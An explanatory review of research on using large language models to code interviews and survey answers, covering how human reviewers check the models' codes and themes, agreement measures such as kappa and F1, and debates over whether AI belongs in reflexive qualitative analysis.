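# Human review of AI-assisted qualitative coding: do reviewers catch the model's errors?

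## How text is coded, and where a reviewer checks the model

Qualitative coding is a way of analysing text in which a reader attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of interviews, open survey answers or online posts. The reader then groups several codes or passages into broader patterns of meaning, called themes. Researchers in health, education and the social sciences use it for questions that are hard to answer with a tick-box survey, such as how patients live with a chronic illness. The work is slow because somebody has to read everything, often more than once. In the last few years, researchers have handed parts of it to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and governments have begun to try the same with answers to public consultations.

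Researchers who use models to code text usually promise that a person checks the result. Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, reviewed 75 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2025. Models helped with coding in 43 of them and with identifying themes in 41, and the review reports human verification in 97%. The only count in its tables that matches this share is the 73 studies that address the need for manual review, which a study can do without recording who checked what. A model may agree with people most of the time, and people may move towards its suggestions, but neither shows that reviewers catch the remaining mistakes. Their chances of doing so depend partly on what they have in front of them when they check, which changes from one stage of coding to the next.

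### From a passage to a theme

In an interview study of how software engineers learn to deal with other people, one engineer says, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) gave such excerpts to GPT-4, which coded this one as "recognition of false empathy" and "observation of inauthentic managerial behavior". "False empathy" is the engineer's own phrase, but nothing in the excerpt shows that the woman was a manager, so a reader would have to check the surrounding interview to confirm it.

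The model then grouped these codes with others, about toxic leaders and bad teamwork, under the theme "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models", meaning that engineers learn how to behave by watching somebody behave badly. The engineer's sentence does not mention learning, but the researchers had already sorted the excerpt under "observational learning", a concept from psychology, and the theme draws as much on that concept as on the quotation. A theme is therefore less directly based on the text than a code is, and a reviewer who checks it needs to know the other passages and the idea that is supposed to connect them.

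### Where the codes come from

GPT-4 was coding inductively here, creating codes from the data as it went. In deductive coding, the analyst fixes the codes before reading and then decides which passages they fit. A codebook lists the codes with their definitions and the rules for applying them. For example, the rule for "false empathy" might be to apply the code to passages where a speaker calls someone's concern insincere, but not to plain rudeness.

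One project can use both deductive and inductive coding. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, had ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet code a focus-group transcript both ways. The deductive coding used ten codes under six themes, and the inductive coding was for comparison with themes that experts had agreed on. A reviewer with a fixed codebook can check whether each code applies to a passage, but has no equivalent list of what the model could have found when the coding is inductive.

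Analysts also differ over what coding is for. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) sorts thematic analysis, the most common method of this kind, into three families. Coding-reliability approaches aim at accurate coding. *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* describes how they tend to fix codes early, often in advance, and test whether different coders reach the same result. Codebook approaches also use a structured list of codes but do not make accuracy the main test of quality. In *Experiences of Diagnostic Delay and Fertility Anxiety Among Women with Endometriosis*, for instance, two researchers coded the transcripts separately, compared their codes, agreed on a codebook and settled differences by going back to the passages. Their initial codes came from the data, so using a codebook does not by itself make coding deductive.

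Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own approach, treats a theme as something the analyst makes by interpreting the data, so a second person who codes differently has not exposed a mistake. *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, an interview study in Jordan, had a second reader go through six early transcripts to prompt other interpretations, and sought no agreement statistic. The families thus differ on whether coding has right answers, and "checking the model" means something different in each.

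They also disagree about what a theme is. *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* repeats a test from Braun and Clarke that a theme is only a topic summary if an analyst could have written it before the analysis, straight from an interview question. "Ease of use" is a topic summary, while "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models" makes a claim about what happened to people. The difference matters to a reviewer because a topic summary is hard to get wrong. "Ease of use" fits any remarks about using a device, whether the speakers liked it or disliked it.

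### What the reviewer sees at each step

Most model-assisted workflows generate codes, merge them, propose themes, assign passages to the themes and pick out quotations. The order varies, and some workflows combine two steps.

Code generation gives the reviewer the most evidence to check. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) split Danish interviews about family life into segments of two questions and two answers, and had a small model produce codes for each segment with a written justification. One interviewee, asked about parental leave, said there was no such thing back then, but she thought they had three months at home with the children. The model coded this as "no formal parental leave" and "duration of parental leave". The segment contains everything a reviewer needs to argue whether three months at home counts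 as no formal leave. The reviewer can also check the justifications against the segments. In another segment, the model justified the code "positive life experience" partly by citing a happy family, but the speaker had mentioned a good life and an apartment. With the passage, code and justification side by side, a reviewer can keep the code, reword it or delete it.

Merging comes next because models produce many codes, often in batches. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of human–robot interaction, ran 31 participants' transcripts through Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four batches and pooled the codes into a single codebook. Merging can greatly reduce the number of codes. In *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2026), Bai and Finkelstein used 17 interviews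 with lung patients, for which human analysts had created 169 codes. Gemini 3 Pro produced 185 codes and merged them into 43, then 15. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 395 codes and merged them into 208, then 129.

At this point the reviewer gets a new name, a new definition and the numbers of the codes that were merged. Bai and Finkelstein used a script to confirm that every number pointed to a real code, so the merged codes could be traced. To judge whether those codes belonged together, the reviewer has to open them, about twelve for each of Gemini's final 15. Ornelas and colleagues had the model give a reason for each merge it proposed, and accepted only some of the merges, because others would have removed distinctions they wanted to keep.

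When the model proposes themes, the reviewer usually sees a title, a description and a list of codes for each. *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) presents a desktop tool that shows each theme as a bucket. The researcher can drag codes between buckets, rename or merge themes, or tell the model in writing what to redo. Some teams skip this check. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) describes a workflow in which people reviewed the model's codes but not its grouping of codes into themes. The stated reason was that they had observed no problems with the grouping, but problems are harder to observe when nobody reviews that step.

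A model can assign text to themes through codes or directly. Jeldtoft and Yousef's model drafted its first themes from 12 random codes, then took the remaining codes one at a time and either placed each under an existing theme or set it aside. Once it had set aside 20, it looked for new themes in 12 of them. One resulting theme was "Struggles in Education", described as covering repetition and bad experiences with teachers. Its ten codes include "economic hardship", "traditional lifestyle" and "limited access to child healthcare". The title and description read well, so a reviewer sees the mismatch only by opening the theme and reading its codes. That takes more work for larger themes, such as one on feminist movements that contains 125 codes.

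The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) takes the direct route with *Consult*, a tool it described in a public record in May 2025. A model extracts topics from batches of consultation responses, condenses them into a shorter list and rewords them neutrally. It then goes through every response again, marks the topics that apply and gives a reason. Users can edit any of this. A reviewer can check the topics marked on a single response much as they would check a code, but a large consultation has over a thousand responses.

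The DeTAILS program searches the original post for each quoted segment and discards any it cannot find word for word, while Hill and colleagues verified quotations by hand. An exact quotation may still not fit its code. One of the 18 researchers who tried DeTAILS accepted a code but thought the quotation did not match it.

All these checks begin from something the model has produced. A reviewer can test a proposed label by reading one passage, but a missing theme does not direct them to any passage. Suppose four of the lung patients had worried about the cost of equipment, and the model had filed their remarks under "practical barriers at home". Each label would be defensible and the list of themes would look complete, but it would omit the worry about money. Only someone who had read the transcripts, or was willing to reread them, would notice the omission. Automation bias, the habit of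 letting an automated output replace one's own checking, is also most harmful when a theme is missing.

Even in small studies, the transcripts are much longer than the list of themes the model produces. Bai and Finkelstein's sets of transcripts averaged about 17,000 words, while the theme lists that Gemini wrote from its most condensed codes averaged 463. A person can reread 17,000 words in an afternoon, but Jeldtoft and Yousef drew their sample from 570 interviews, and nobody rereads that many to check for a missing theme. Ornelas and colleagues had people read all the data before the model's first step, so the reviewer could at least compare the output with what they remembered. Some of the 25 researchers at their workshop went further and argued that analysts who don't code by hand never become familiar with the data.

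### Measures of agreement

Studies score a model by comparing its codes with a reference standard, usually a person's coding. Suppose a person applies a code to 20 of 100 passages, a model applies it to 25 of the same 100, and both apply it to 15.

| | Model applies the code | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person applies the code | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Person does not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

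Percentage agreement is the share of passages on which the two made the same decision, including the 70 that both left blank, so it is (15 + 70) / 100 = 85%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far this agreement exceeds chance. If the two had applied the code at random, at the same rates, both would have applied it to 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of passages and both would have withheld it from 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, for 65% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

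Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

The same table yields figures from 0.57 to 0.85, mostly because the measures differ in how they treat the 70 blanks, the passages where neither the person nor the model applied the code. Blanks make up most of the percentage agreement, kappa discounts them, and precision, recall and F1 leave them out. For a rare code, high percentage agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the model applies the code correctly. A model that never applied the code would still agree with the person on 80% of passages, with a kappa and recall of zero. Adding 900 more blanks to the original table would raise agreement to 98.5% and kappa to about 0.66,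 but leave F1 unchanged.

Precision and recall also depend on different reviewing tasks, checking the passages the model marked and searching the ones it didn't. Ten of the 25 marked passages have surplus labels, so a reviewer who reads them finds an error in every two or three. The five omissions are among the 75 unmarked passages, or one in fifteen. A reviewer who checked only the marked passages and made no mistakes would raise precision to 1.00 and agreement to 95%, but recall would remain at 0.75.

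A response can carry several themes, and DSIT cautions that its accuracy figure gives no credit for partial matches, so if the person marks cost and safety and the model marks only cost, the response counts as a failure. In inductive coding, the person and the model may use different lists of codes, so someone must decide which of the model's codes correspond to which of the person's before comparing their work.

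The reference standard matters as much as the formula. Sharma and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 for the first round of codes and 1.00 for themes, but they compared the model's output with the version their 18 participants left after seeing and editing it, so the score measures how little participants changed. The 1.00 for themes could mean that the themes were excellent, or that participants accepted them without close scrutiny in sessions of little more than two hours.

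## What counts as an error when human coders disagree

When a model's codes are scored against a reference standard, every difference counts as a mistake by the model. Some differences are the model's mistakes, but others are mistakes by the person who coded the reference, or readings that two careful analysts could both defend. Researchers need to decide which differences are the model's errors before they can calculate what share of those errors reviewers catch.

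### From misquotation to interpretation

The differences form a scale, according to what a reviewer needs in order to settle them.

| Kind of difference | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable mistake | The model quotes a sentence that nobody said, gives the interviewer's words to the participant, or codes "I wasn't worried about the cost" as worry about cost | The transcript |
| Breach of the codebook | The model applies "false empathy" to plain rudeness, which the rule for that code excludes | The transcript and the written definition |
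| Difference of interpretation | A nurse says she has stopped speaking up in meetings, which one analyst codes as exhaustion and another as protest | No document, so the analysts have to argue from the rest of the interview |

It can be hard to decide whether a shortened quotation is an error. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, had GPT-4o code interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. One practitioner complained that parents who attend group therapy never get childcare, which she called a basic thing that "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o dropped the words in between and quoted her as saying "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". Every word is hers, but the sentence can now mean that the service has no duty to provide childcare. De Paoli counts this as the kind of ellipsis researchers use to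 shorten a quotation, and points out that the published article had trimmed the same passage. He found such cuts in four of 21 sampled quotations and classed all 21 as present in the data. An exact-match check would have rejected those four, so the error rate is either zero or 19%, depending on the rule.

Irony is harder because the transcript may not contain the evidence needed to recognize it. Suppose an interviewer asks a patient about a new appointments app and she answers, "Oh lovely, another password to remember." The model codes this as a positive view of the app. If she goes on to say that she deleted the app, the transcript contradicts the code. If the interview moves on, the reviewer would have to judge from her tone, which the transcript leaves out.

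A passage can also support two codes. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from dieting and eating-disorder forums. The codebook for these posts defines "thinspiration" as a drive for thinness and "weight loss" as "body weight loss". A post about wanting to lose weight and be thin seems to fit both. If the human coder chose only "thinspiration", the model's "weight loss" label counts as an error, although the definition doesn't specify whether wanting to lose weight is enough. If the definition added "only for weight already lost", the same label would violate the codebook.

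A single code can combine fact and interpretation. In GPT-4's "observation of inauthentic managerial behavior", "managerial" is a factual claim about the woman's job, but another analyst might have written "manipulative" instead of "inauthentic". Ornelas and colleagues describe their review of such codes as more a dialogue than a correction. Dialogue suits the choice between "inauthentic" and "manipulative", but a wrong claim about the woman's job needs correcting.

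### Choosing a reference standard

The reference standard that takes the least work is one person's coding. It shows how well a model reproduces that person's reading, which may be all that a researcher working alone wants to know. However, it cannot separate the model's mistakes from the person's. If the person forgets a label and the model correctly applies it, the model's label counts as an error.

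A majority vote removes many such slips. If three people each mislabel 10% of passages independently, the majority is wrong on only about 3%. But people often make the same mistake. If two of the three take the remark about the password literally, the vote records their misreading as the correct answer. It also records a 2–1 split the same way as a unanimous decision, so a model that matches the outvoted coder on a debatable passage is penalized as much as one that misreads an obvious passage.

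Discussing their differences can help experts choose better codes, because an expert who noticed that a remark was ironic can point to the next line of the transcript and persuade the others. But the experts may also defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. Only the codes they assigned before the discussion show how far the text alone had led them to the consensus.

Another option is to check whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, without deciding which answer is right. This helps most with codes that are hard for everybody. Matveyenko and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.23 on codes about attitude or intent, such as whether a tweet favours Catalan independence or counts as hate speech. It is hard to tell whether that low figure reflects a weak model or a difficult code without a second person's coding of the same tweets. But a model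 can agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still code worse. Two people may differ on ten passages out of 100 because all ten are debatable, while a model differs from each of them on ten because it has missed negations.

These standards work best when everyone applies the same list of codes. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, argue that a single correct list contradicts the purpose of inductive coding, which is to find as many aspects of the data as possible. Instead, they had four people and four differently prompted versions of one model code the same 127 online messages, and merged the results. They measured how much of the pooled list each coder found, how many codes were unique to that coder, and how far each coder's codes diverged from everyone else's. When they gave one version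 an irrelevant conversation to code, its divergence rose to 75.7%, compared with 64.9% for an ordinary run.

The pooled list can therefore reveal when a coder's codes no longer reflect the data, but it is less useful for judging a single code. A code that only one coder found raises the novelty score whether it is a real insight or has no basis in the data. A version told to produce as many codes as possible also scored higher than the ordinary run on both coverage and novelty.

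### When judges blame the human label

Matveyenko and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested their own assistant, Muse. It scores how well a short excerpt fits a code, from 1 to 10, and applies the code if the score is above a chosen threshold. On codes the team considered clearly defined, a combination of three models agreed with existing human labels at a kappa of 0.71. The team then used the Reddit forum posts and a sample set of interviews about sustainability to examine why the remaining labels differed.

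The team sampled 50 cases from each dataset in which the model had applied a code and the person had not (false positives). They also sampled 50 cases from Reddit in which the person had applied a code and the model had not (false negatives), but the sustainability interviews had only three. The team judged that the human label departed from the code's definition in 66% of the Reddit false positives, 74% of the Reddit false negatives and 96% of the sustainability false positives. If the team is right, most of the model's apparent errors in these samples were at least partly due to the human labels.

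Two of the study's authors, both experienced qualitative researchers, made these judgements using a list of causes that two other authors had begun. They had the code's definition, other passages that people had given the same code, and all the human codes on the excerpt. They also had the model's answer, its confidence score and its written reasoning, whereas the original coders had left only their labels. The study includes no blind comparison to show how much seeing the model's answer and reasoning influenced the judges. The reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. *From bullshit to friction*, a 2026 workshop paper about reflexive analysis, calls such self-explanations unfaithful.

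When the two expert judges worked separately, their kappa averaged 0.11 across the causes, barely better than chance. After several meetings, it was 0.91. The disagreements they had to resolve included whether the person or the model was at fault. The percentages therefore reflect a consensus the judges reached through discussion.

The causes also overlap. The judges attributed 80% of the Reddit false positives, wholly or partly, to a code whose definition was too vague. Since they attributed 66% to a person departing from the definition, they must have given both explanations for at least 46%. Both can be true because the judges also looked at how people had used the code elsewhere. But the vaguer the definition, the harder it is to show that somebody departed from it. In 35% of the Reddit false positives, the judges also found model errors that they could not explain.

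The team also did not know what the original coders had intended. A label that breaks a written definition may follow an unwritten rule, and the team had found one in another dataset, of tweets about Catalan independence. The coders had to mark every tweet as in favour, against or neutral, but Muse did not receive that instruction when it applied one code at a time.

Some evidence of human error does not depend on the two judges. Disagreement between the model and the human labels rose modestly over the last 200 or so Reddit posts. The coders may have grown tired, but harder posts towards the end would also increase disagreement.

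Matveyenko and colleagues conclude that their agreement figures are probably lower bounds. But the judges examined only disagreements, so they could overturn a human label in the model's favour but could not find passages that the person and the model had both labelled wrongly. Suppose that in the earlier example of 100 passages, where kappa was 0.57, judges side with the model on seven of the ten passages that only the model marked and on four of the five that only the person marked. Kappa rises to 0.89, although the model's output has not changed. If the judges then check the 15 passages that both marked and find that five do not meet the definition, kappa falls to 0.74.

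### The reflexive objection

All of this assumes that a passage has a right code, or at least a best one, which Braun and Clarke's reflexive approach denies. With three co-authors, they turned to generative AI in an open letter on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

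1. Reflexive analysis requires a researcher who interprets from a particular position and reflects on how that position shapes the result.
2. A generative model predicts text statistically and does not understand the world or the meaning of language.
3. A model therefore cannot make meaning or do reflexive analysis.
4. Interpretation runs through every phase of the analysis, including initial coding.
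5. Researchers should therefore not use generative AI in any phase of it.

The fourth step is implicit, but the conclusion depends on it, because a model that cannot interpret might still help with a phase that involves no interpretation. The letter also includes objections on grounds of social and environmental justice, which Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises as damage to the environment and harm to the workers who filter toxic content. These objections may be reasons not to use a model, but they do not affect whether a given code is wrong.

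The first premise defines reflexive analysis, so no benchmark could refute it. A model might produce themes that experts could not tell from a colleague's and still not be a researcher with a position to reflect on. The claim about understanding is broader and could also rule models out of other qualitative work. Nguyen and Welch (2025) take this broader view in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, calling the interpretation of meaning an inherently human capability.

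De Paoli replies that nobody can settle whether a machine understands. Following Alan Turing, he replaces the question with a test of whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. Jowsey and others had earlier tested Microsoft's Copilot on the parenting interviews, giving it the whole dataset and every step of the analysis in one prompt. Copilot returned eight themes, all about parents, though the study also covered practitioners. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and separated the steps. He obtained themes for both groups and could match many of them to the published ones.

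He did the matching himself, mostly from the themes' names, and he doubts that the result improves on the original analysis. The experiment does show that much of Copilot's failure came from how the researchers had used it. But the letter does not ask for resemblance to a human analysis, so the experiment does not affect its first premise.

Other replies accept more of the argument but dispute that it justifies a complete ban. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity and bias but denies that they justify rejecting every use. She would distinguish AI-led analysis from human-led analysis. *From bullshit to friction* accepts that models cannot do genuine reflexive analysis but still sees a role for them in prompting researchers to think again. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*,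 warn that outright rejection would cut qualitative research off from wider developments. James Goh, who has a commercial interest as the founder of an AI research platform, uses the concern for justice to argue against rejection in Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. He argues that shutting off such tools affects whose experiences institutions hear about.

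Greenhalgh's distinction seems the most useful of these, but it depends on what the person does. A researcher who accepts nearly every code and theme a model proposes leads the analysis in name only.

### Errors on either view

The two sides do agree that a participant's exact words are not a matter of interpretation. In their test of Copilot, Jowsey and others classed seven of its eight quotations from the parenting study as fabricated. They checked the published article in the same way and found altered wording in three of its 60 quotations. De Paoli answered with a count of his own.

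The same should hold when a code attributes a statement to the wrong speaker or reverses a negation. An analyst who regards themes as interpretations still claims to interpret what the participant said. If the patient with the password says she deleted the app because she hated it, the code "positive view of the app" is wrong whether or not themes are interpretations.

Departing from the codebook is an error only for analysts who have committed to fixed definitions. A reflexive analyst who broadens "false empathy" to include rudeness may be developing the analysis, but in a coding-reliability study the same change would make the counts meaningless. A coding-reliability team would want to agree on whether the nurse who stopped speaking up was showing exhaustion or protest, while a reflexive analyst might keep both readings. Both would count a false quotation or a reversed negation as an error,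 so a study that plants these, rather than debatable codes, can measure what reviewers catch without taking a side in this dispute.

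## How closely language models match human coding

Hill and colleagues compared how three AI systems and two human analysts coded a transcript of about 12,000 words. The transcript came from a July 2025 meeting where seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for recommending physical activity. The AI systems were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that makes ChatGPT act as a qualitative coder. All five coders followed the same written rules, and the analysts and AI systems did not see each other's work. The analysts had no part in designing the study.

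### One focus group, five coders

A panel of three researchers created the reference standard by agreeing on ten codes and applying them to the participants' 124 segments of speech. A segment could have any number of the ten codes, so each coder made 1,240 yes-or-no decisions.

| Coder | Agreement with panel | Kappa | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 91.7% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Analyst 2 | 93.8% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
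| ChatGPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.8% | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| QualiGPT | 93.3% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Blank sheet (calculated) | 92–94% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what a coder would score by applying no codes at all. Hill and colleagues put the average share of decisions where the panel applied a code at 7.8%, which would give a blank sheet 92.2% agreement. Their recall and F1 figures fit a smaller share, about 6.3%, or 78 labels. A blank sheet would then reach 93.7%, level with the best coders in the table. (Spread over ten codes, 78 labels is 7.8 per code, so the published percentage may really be a count.)

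The team also ran a non-inferiority test, which checks that a model scores no more than a preset margin below people. They used Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when codes are rare, and set the margin at 0.03. All three systems passed, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored significantly higher than the human average. However, AC1 hardly separates good coding from no coding on this transcript. The analysts averaged 0.92 and the models 0.93, but a coder who applied no codes would score about the same.

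Recall and F1 are more informative. If the panel applied 78 labels, the average model found about 23 of them and added about 25 that the panel had not applied. The average analyst found about 27 and added about 39. The models matched the panel about as well as the analysts did, but neither group matched it closely. A reviewer who checked all of the roughly 50 labels from the average model would not see the 55 or so that it missed.

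The panel's own agreement is much higher, at a kappa of 0.93, but its members did not code blind. One researcher coded the transcript, and a second marked disagreements with that coding. Seeing the first researcher's answers could explain much of the gap between 0.93 and the outside analysts' 0.25 and 0.42. So could the fact that the second researcher had helped write the codes and knew what they were meant to cover, while the analysts did not.

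For the inductive task, the panel wrote 14 codes, and each coder's list was scored from 1 to 5 on how closely it expressed each one. ChatGPT-5 and one analyst averaged 4.07, QualiGPT 3.93, and Claude 4 Sonnet and the other analyst 3.64. Only ChatGPT-5 passed the non-inferiority test (p = 0.043), although Claude's average equalled that of one of the two analysts. With so few codes, a single low score can substantially lower an average. Claude scored 1 on fragmented care, where ChatGPT-5 scored 5, and QualiGPT scored 1 on harm from generic advice.

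Finally, a researcher looked up each segment that the models had cited as evidence in the inductive task and judged whether it supported the code.

| | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments cited | 34 | 55 | 79 |
| Full match | 31 | 45 | 71 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| No match | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Facilitator's words coded | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Share with any error | 8.8% | 18.2% | 10.1% |

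On average across the three systems, 12.4% of segments had some error, and 1.2% did not match at all. Two-thirds of the errors came from coding the facilitators' words, which the rules forbade. The transcript clearly labelled those words, so a short script could catch all of these errors, but a person would need to check the seven partial or failed matches. The check covers only the evidence a model cited, so a model with a low error rate could still have omitted a lot.

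### Long interviews and short answers

Llama 3 made the opposite kind of mistake in *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data* (Balt, Salmi and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on 38 Dutch interviews with people who had lost somebody to railway suicide. The team ran the 70-billion-parameter version on its own server because the interviews were sensitive. Two researchers had coded the interviews independently in 2022, and a third had confirmed the consensus, so the model could not have influenced the reference standard.

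The prompt contained a code's definition, one passage where the code applied and one where it did not. The model then had to say whether a new passage mentioned the topic, and was told to assume "False" unless the text explicitly proved otherwise. Across 33 codes, its accuracy averaged 84% and its kappa 0.68. Accuracy was lower, at 78%, when all 6,874 decisions were pooled, because the model did worse on several of the most common codes.

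The test set contained equal numbers of passages with and without each code. The model applied the code to 91% of the passages that had it, but also to 35% of those that did not. (The published table shows different figures because its columns headed sensitivity and specificity match precision and negative predictive value when recalculated from the counts.) In an ordinary transcript, most passages lack any given code. If the same error rates held for 1,000 passages, 100 of which had the code, the model would label 91 passages correctly and about 320 wrongly, so fewer than one in four of its labels would be right.

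Balt and colleagues prefer false positives to omissions, since confirming a model's labels takes less time than searching for the ones it missed. That is reasonable, but it depends on how many labels the reviewer has to confirm. They also suggest that some of the false positives may be defensible. The researchers often chose the single best code for a passage about preparing for suicide, while the model applied every code that fitted.

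Models came closer to the reference standard on short survey answers. In *A golden era for open-ended questions?*, Hudde and Taflinger (2026) asked young Americans why they would or would not date a supporter of the other political party. The 1,419 answers averaged 15 words. The researchers developed 15 codes, such as "unwilling: conflict" and "willing: tolerant", and agreed on the coding of every answer. They then gave two master's students and eight models the same two-page instructions.

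The students reached kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' coding, and their kappa with each other was 0.60. Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.72 against the researchers' coding and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.71. GPT-5.2 also beat the students significantly, but the smallest OpenAI and Mistral models did considerably worse than the students. Every answer received a code, so a coder could not score well by leaving blanks. The answers were also mostly self-contained, whereas a remark in a focus group may make sense only as a reply to another speaker.

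Hudde and Taflinger ran the models again, this time giving them 200 examples of answers that the researchers had already coded. Every model except GPT-5 nano improved, most of all on answers where at least one student had departed from the benchmark, probably because the examples showed how the researchers resolve doubtful cases. The students had no such examples, so the second run is not a fair comparison of models and people, but it is more useful to a research team that wants its own judgements applied to thousands of further answers.

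Even so, on 17% of the answers, neither student matched the researchers. A model that agrees with the benchmark on one of these answers has learned to code like the researchers, but its code may not be correct.

### Why themes can match when passages do not

A comparison of themes usually counts each theme once, however often it occurs. Suppose participants mention loneliness in 40 passages and a model identifies 12 of them. The model will probably still produce a theme about loneliness, so the theme counts as matched even though passage-level recall is only 30%. One clear passage may be enough to produce the theme, and further mistakes do not lower the score.

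The railway interviews show the effect within a single study. One code covered the dead person's behaviour in their last months. When the model coded individual passages, its accuracy was 62% and its kappa was 0.24. Balt and colleagues also ran it over whole interviews in overlapping windows of up to 300 words, and recorded only whether the code appeared anywhere in each interview. By that measure, accuracy was 97%. The researchers had found the behaviour in all 38 interviews, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

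The problem didn't show in the summaries either. One researcher rated the model's summaries of this code as adequate or good in 34 of the 38 interviews, and another did so in 35. A summary can be useful even if the model drew it from too many passages, because the relevant ones are among them. A good rating is therefore only weak evidence that the model coded the right passages, and the summaries can't be used to count how often people described a change in behaviour.

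Rare codes produce the reverse pattern. For travel to the site by public transport, the model coded 11 of 12 test passages correctly (92%), but its accuracy fell to 21% over whole interviews. It reported public transport in 35 of the 38 interviews, although the researchers had found it in only five. Each interview had dozens of chances for a false positive, and one that survived the filtering was enough to make the model's coding of that interview wrong.

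Across all codes, interview-level accuracy was 67%. The researchers had marked the code as present in 65% of code-interview pairs, so answering yes every time would have been almost as accurate. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.23.

*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* (Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a case study of Australian opinion on COVID-19 measures, also found a gap, though it compared two different tasks. The study used news alerts and tweets from December 2022 to February 2023. Two people labelled 400 of each as positive, negative or neutral towards a measure such as masks or vaccination. They agreed with a kappa of 0.69 on the news and 0.75 on the tweets. GPT-4 received the items with a prompt containing no examples, and its kappa with one of the two people stayed below 0.5. It matched the human label on 55% of the positive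 tweets and 38% of the neutral ones.

The labelling rule was difficult because a tweet attacking opponents of vaccination counted as positive towards vaccines. The team had also removed punctuation and stop words, the common words that text-processing programs often discard. Lists of stop words can include "not", so some of the failures may come from how the data was prepared.

GPT-4 seemed to do much better at finding themes. It produced 20, of which 13 received the top rating for matching the human analysis and seven received a partial rating. All 20 counted as "very reasonable". One author gave every rating and had also labelled the full dataset by sentiment. GPT-4 then received the positive and negative items in separate files, so it did not have to do the sorting it had struggled with.

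The themes were also easy to match. They include "Mask mandates", "Vaccine mandates and resistance" and "Lockdowns and societal effects", and the search terms used to collect the data included "mask", "mandate", "vaccine" and "lockdown". Anyone who knew the search terms could have guessed much of the list. Several of the themes are topic summaries by Braun and Clarke's test, and matching one is weak evidence of how well the model read any particular tweet. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that GPT-4's summaries lacked the social context in the human ones.

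### What a similarity score measures

Some studies use a program instead of a human judge. Bai and Finkelstein did this with interviews from three studies of home rehabilitation for patients with interstitial lung disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a disorder in which the heart races when a person stands up. They compared themes from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with those the original researchers had published. Each model received standard prompts that included the study's background, and ran once for each of five workflows.

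A separate language model turned the text of each theme into a list of 768 numbers, called a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

where the top is the sum of the products of their matching entries and the bottom is the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Texts with similar content should receive vectors that point in similar directions.

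Average similarity ranged from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale that ends at 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually scored highest. However, themes from the same study score well above zero even when they don't match. For example, the human theme "biofeedback and self-monitoring" scored between 0.89 and 0.96 with its matches from the three models, but it also scored 0.80 with a theme about motivation and the logistics of exercising at home, and 0.75 with one about learning to use the system. All of these themes concern participants, equipment and exercise, which probably accounts for much of their similarity.

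Scores may therefore be useful only above about 0.75, and an average of 0.84 could include some poor matches. The study does not compare two human analyses of the same interviews, a comparison Bai and Finkelstein recommend for future work.

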